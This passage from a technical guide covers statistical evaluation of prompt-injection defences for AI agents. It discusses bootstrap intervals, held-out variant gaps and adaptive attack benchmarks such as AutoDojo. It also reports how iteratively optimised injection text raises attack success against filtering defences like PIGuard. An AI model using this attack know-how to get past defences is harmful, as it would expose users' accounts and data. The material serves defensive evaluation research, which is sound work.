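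Running five development variants of each template would narrow the interval only slightly. If the ASR were still 5% and ρ were 0.5, the Wilson interval would be 1.8–13.1%. The extra variants help much more with estimating the gap.

### Resampling by template

The correction for similar variants is meant for a single rate, and applying it to the difference between two rates usually overstates the uncertainty. The development and held-out variants share templates, so a template that is easy to attack raises both rates, and its effect largely cancels out in the difference. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in agents' stored memories, illustrates this with runs that shared a random seed. Adjusting for the shared seeds made the standard error of one rate 1.85 times as large, but multiplied the standard errors of differences between matched runs by only 0.93 to 1.15.

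When every template has the same number of variants, the corrected gap is the average of the 40 template gaps. Suppose attacks on one template succeed against the defended agent in 0 of 1 development runs and 2 of 5 held-out runs, and against the undefended agent in 1 of 1 and 4 of 5. That template's corrected gap is (40 − 0) − (80 − 100) = 60 points. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the 40 template gaps divided by √40. If the standard deviation is 50 points, the standard error is 7.9 and the 95% interval around 18 points runs from about 2.5 to 33.5. Because the whole interval is above zero, it is good evidence of some overfitting, but it is too wide to show how much.

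More development variants reduce this uncertainty, because a single unusual run no longer determines a template's development score. For the undefended agent's change of −2 points alone, the margin of error is about 12 points with one development variant per template and about 7 with five, assuming ρ is 0.5 between any two variants of a template.

A *bootstrap* can calculate the interval even if templates have different numbers of variants. It draws many artificial benchmarks from the real results:

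```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw 40 templates at random, allowing repeats
    for each one drawn, keep all its runs together:
        development and held-out, with and without the defence
    calculate the corrected gap from these runs
report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 10,000 gaps
```

Resampling individual runs instead of whole groups would separate matched variants and lose the advantage of matching them. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a benchmark of defences against social engineering, resamples its 20 families of scenarios as whole groups and uses the same draws for every model and every matched comparison. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) applies the method to the difference between each defence and no defence, with 90 cases. The Python library *evalci* (2026) has a function that resamples whole groups.

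Simulations by Bowyer and colleagues suggest that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow in small samples. In their tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size. With 40 templates, a designer should be cautious about a bootstrap interval that only just excludes zero, such as one that starts at 2.5 points.

### What zero successes can rule out

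If no attack succeeds in n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on the true ASR is about 3 ÷ n. For 200 held-out runs without a success, the limit depends on how similar the variants are:

| Assumption | Independent tests | Upper limit on the ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of a template are independent | 200 | 1.5% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 67 | 4.5% |
| Variants of a template always agree | 40 | 7.5% |

The designer can't tell from the results which row is right because the results are all the same, so ρ has to come from other runs, or the designer has to use the most cautious row. The bootstrap doesn't help either, since every artificial benchmark also has zero successes and the interval has no width. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) reports this problem in an AgentDojo experiment that compared attacks on agents with and without a long history. No attack on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in either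 condition, so the paper reports the observed difference of zero without an interval.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of such evidence by comparing how likely the result is under two possible rates. With 67 independent tests, zero successes are (0.95 ÷ 0.90)⁶⁷, or about 37, times as likely at a true ASR of 5% as at 10%, but only about 1.4 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%. A clean result on this benchmark is therefore strong evidence against an ASR of 10%, but it can hardly distinguish 1% from 0.5%.

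### What the pattern of results suggests

The gaps in ASR and utility, together with the role-reversed pairs, can narrow down what a defence depends on.

| Result on the held-out variants | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| ASR rises with the defence but not without it | The defence stored the attacker's old domain, path or account number | Change one kind of value at a time |
| Utility falls while ASR stays low | The defence allows only the old recipients or folders, or refuses anything unfamiliar | Run the variants without attacks and list the refused calls |
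| Neither ASR nor utility changes | The defence doesn't depend on these values, or the benchmark is too small to detect that it does | Check the interval, then change the wording, tools and templates |
| The undefended agent's results change too | The new values are harder or easier, the agent reads the attack less often, or the model had seen the old tests | Repeat the fairness checks and try a second set of new values |
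| Only role-reversed pairs fail | The defence consults a stored list before it checks where a value came from | Make pairs from values that the builders have never seen |

The worked example matches the first row. To find which value is responsible, the designer can change one value at a time, such as the attacker's domain and then the customer ID, using new values reserved for this purpose. If the ASR is about 20% with a new attacker domain but stays near 5% after each of the other changes, the defence probably depends on the domain. The designer can check this by putting the old domain back into variants in which everything else is new. If the ASR returns to about 5%, a stored domain is by far the most likely explanation.

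When utility falls, the refused calls usually show why. A policy that has stored the old account manager's address refuses every new one, while a classifier that reacts to suspicious names refuses invoice-vault.example but may accept a plainer domain. Utility can also fall because the defence removes something the agent needs and the agent gives up. The log then contains no refused call, but comparing the tool outputs before and after filtering would show what was removed.

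A defence that has stored domains can fail on role-reversed pairs yet pass on new domains. This could happen if its builders combined defence B's check with two lists from the development variants, one of trusted domains and one of hostile ones. New domains are on neither list, so the policy looks them up correctly in the request and the customer record. When the account manager and the attacker swap their old domains, the lists give the wrong answer before the policy reaches that check. If this is the cause, role-reversed pairs made from new domains should pass. If they also fail, the defence is probably judging domains by how trustworthy their names sound.

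If the undefended agent's results change between the original benchmark and the variants, the designer should find out why before interpreting the other patterns, because a flaw in the variants could produce any of them. The correction can adjust for a small change but not for flawed variants.

### What a small gap leaves open

A defence that does nothing has no gap, because its ASR is equally high on the old and new values. The gap is therefore useful only alongside the held-out ASR and utility.

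A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be large. If the estimate is 4 points with a margin of error of 15, the true gap could be 19. To claim that a defence doesn't overfit, the designer has to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance when it tests whether a model's behaviour has changed.

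Meeting a strict limit takes many templates. If the estimated gap is zero and the template gaps have a standard deviation of 50 points, a margin of error of 10 points requires about 96 templates, and a margin of 5 points requires about 384. If extra development variants reduce the standard deviation to 30 points, these numbers fall to about 35 and 138.

Chance variation between runs can also hide a small gap or produce a false one. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a software repair benchmark. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. A difference of two or three points between single runs of the old and new variants is therefore weak evidence of a real gap.

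Even a precisely measured gap of zero is evidence only about the values that changed. The defence might still rely on the wording of the attacks, the order in which the agent reads things or the limited set of tools. Above all, the attack text in a fixed test was written without knowledge of the defence, whereas a real attacker can change approach after a failed attempt.

### AutoDojo: attacks that respond to the defence

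*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much that difference matters. It is a benchmark that generates new attack text for each combination of agent and defence, and it supplied the optimised attacks used to test SPILLWAY. A language model proposes a text, the benchmark runs it and reports only how many attacks succeeded, and the model uses that result to propose another. After six rounds, the benchmark keeps the best new text. The attacking model has no access to the defence's code or the agent's internal workings, and it is not told which defence is running.

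Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five main models, with tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The table covers only the AgentDojo tasks and compares AutoDojo with AgentDojo's standard attack, whose wording is fixed.

| Defence | Agent's model | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | GPT-4o-mini | 7.2% | 15.4% |
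| DRIFT | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| DRIFT | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter filter what the agent reads, while DRIFT mainly restricts what it may do. The largest increases are for the filters, and the size of those increases depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024 that follows injected instructions easily, so the 28% doesn't predict the rate for current agents. Keeping the best of several attempts can inflate a score by chance, as it does when builders choose among versions of a defence, but chance can't explain a rise from zero to 28%.

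A low ASR under the fixed attack may also have nothing to do with the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, that attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence would have looked effective.

Some defences were more effective. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's attack success rate was 7.7% against Progent, compared with 52.4% against the undefended agent. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced utility without attack more than any other defence. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced utility without attack by a quarter to a half because they removed content the agent needed. On Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT lowered utility without attack from 70.2% to 45.6%.

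Ma and colleagues also found that the user's request affects how well a defence works. They sorted requests by how much each one leaves to outside content. Some specify the action and all its details, some leave out a detail such as the recipient, and others ask the agent to do whatever a document lists. On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, AutoDojo's ASR was 17.3% for fully specified requests and 54.2% for those that left the action open. The ASR against Progent and DRIFT stayed at or below 11% for all three kinds. The billing test belongs in the middle category because it specifies the actions but leaves the account manager's address to the customer record. However many new addresses it includes, a benchmark with only such requests could miss a weakness that appears when the user delegates more.

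AutoDojo's new texts keep AgentDojo's original attacker accounts and addresses, which limits how well it can detect parameter overfitting. A policy that had merely memorised these details would have a low ASR, even though an attacker could bypass it by opening another account.

### An adaptive test of Progent

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an adaptive attack can defeat Progent, a defence that enforces its rules outside the model. Progent's final check on each tool call follows fixed rules, but a language model writes and updates the policy, and the adaptive attack targets that model.

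The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on three AgentDojo applications. For each application, Narisetty and colleagues combined the first eight user tasks with all the attacker tasks and ran everything three times. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR).

| Application | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
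| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced the mean ASR to about a sixth of its undefended level, and the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one. The office tasks can't show whether the defence works, because no attack succeeded on them even without it. In the run that Narisetty and colleagues examined, the agent had read the hostile text and ignored it. Without the office tasks, the mean ASR was 38.7% with no defence, 6.4% with Progent under the standard attack, and 4.0% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

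The experiment lacks a fourth condition, the adaptive attack against the undefended agent, so nobody can tell whether Progent stopped the attack or the attack was already weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the new wording made the agent less likely to obey, which would explain why the ASR on Slack fell. The correction for the held-out gap addresses the same problem by running the undefended agent on both sets.

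The reported margins of error also understate the uncertainty. Narisetty and colleagues report 4.2% ± 0.3 for Progent, but the 0.3 reflects variation between three runs of the same tasks, not the uncertainty from using only eight user tasks per application. On banking, the increase from 1.9% to 3.7% corresponds to an increase from four successful attacks to eight, out of 216.

In this setting, the protection reduced utility under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. The small model also wrote Progent's policies, and a stronger one might have written better ones. Narisetty and colleagues call the results preliminary, and their company builds security products on this kind of defence. Even so, their result is broadly in line with the 7.7% that Ma and colleagues found with a different attack and model, and with the 0.5–4.2% that Progent's developers reported for their adaptive attacks.

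### Fixed variants or adaptive attacks

One view is that only adaptive attacks measure security, because an attacker doesn't have to use the benchmark's wording and can keep trying after a failure. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of 12 published defences by Nasr and colleagues. Most of the defences had reported an ASR near zero, but adaptive attacks raised it above 90% for most of them. On this view, a low ASR on fixed variants shows that a defence resists a list of known attacks, and changing the account numbers only makes the list longer.

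That is right for security claims, but adaptive tests also have weaknesses. A successful attack proves that a defence can fail, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attacker was not good enough. Ma and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers that broke 13 defences whose developers had already tested them against adaptive attacks. Kaur explains when a failed attack is informative. For illustration, if an attack would succeed against 90% of weak defences and 10% of strong ones, one failure multiplies the odds that the defence is strong by nine. If it would succeed against 85% of strong defences, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. So besides having a high success rate against undefended agents, the attack should also succeed against a deliberately weakened copy of the defence.

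Fixed variants take less compute than adaptive attacks and are easier to repeat. The worked example needs 480 runs, half of them without the defence, and those 240 can serve as the baseline for every defence tested on the same agent at the same time. AutoDojo runs at least six candidate texts for every attack target, and has to start again for each defence and model. Because it produces different attacks for each defence, a difference in ASR can also reflect how well the search went. Fixed variants avoid this problem by giving every defence the same test. They also make results easier to diagnose. A designer who changes only the attacker's domain knows what caused the result, whereas a successful adaptive text may differ from the original in many ways.

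The two methods find different faults. The table shows what each would probably reveal about three defences in the billing test.

| Defence | New values, fixed wording | Old values, adaptive wording | New values, adaptive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A, with its list of attack domains | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| A classifier that recognises the development wording | Passes | Fails | Fails |
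| Defence B, which looks up the destination | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless the attack finds another fault |

The first column shows whether a good score depends on values the builders had seen. A developer deciding whether to deploy a defence also needs the last column. To fill it in, the designer can let the attacking program choose its destination from a pool of unauthorised addresses, and have the checker count a transfer to any of them as a successful attack. The designer should run the fixed variants first, because a failure in the last column could come from the new values, the new wording or both.
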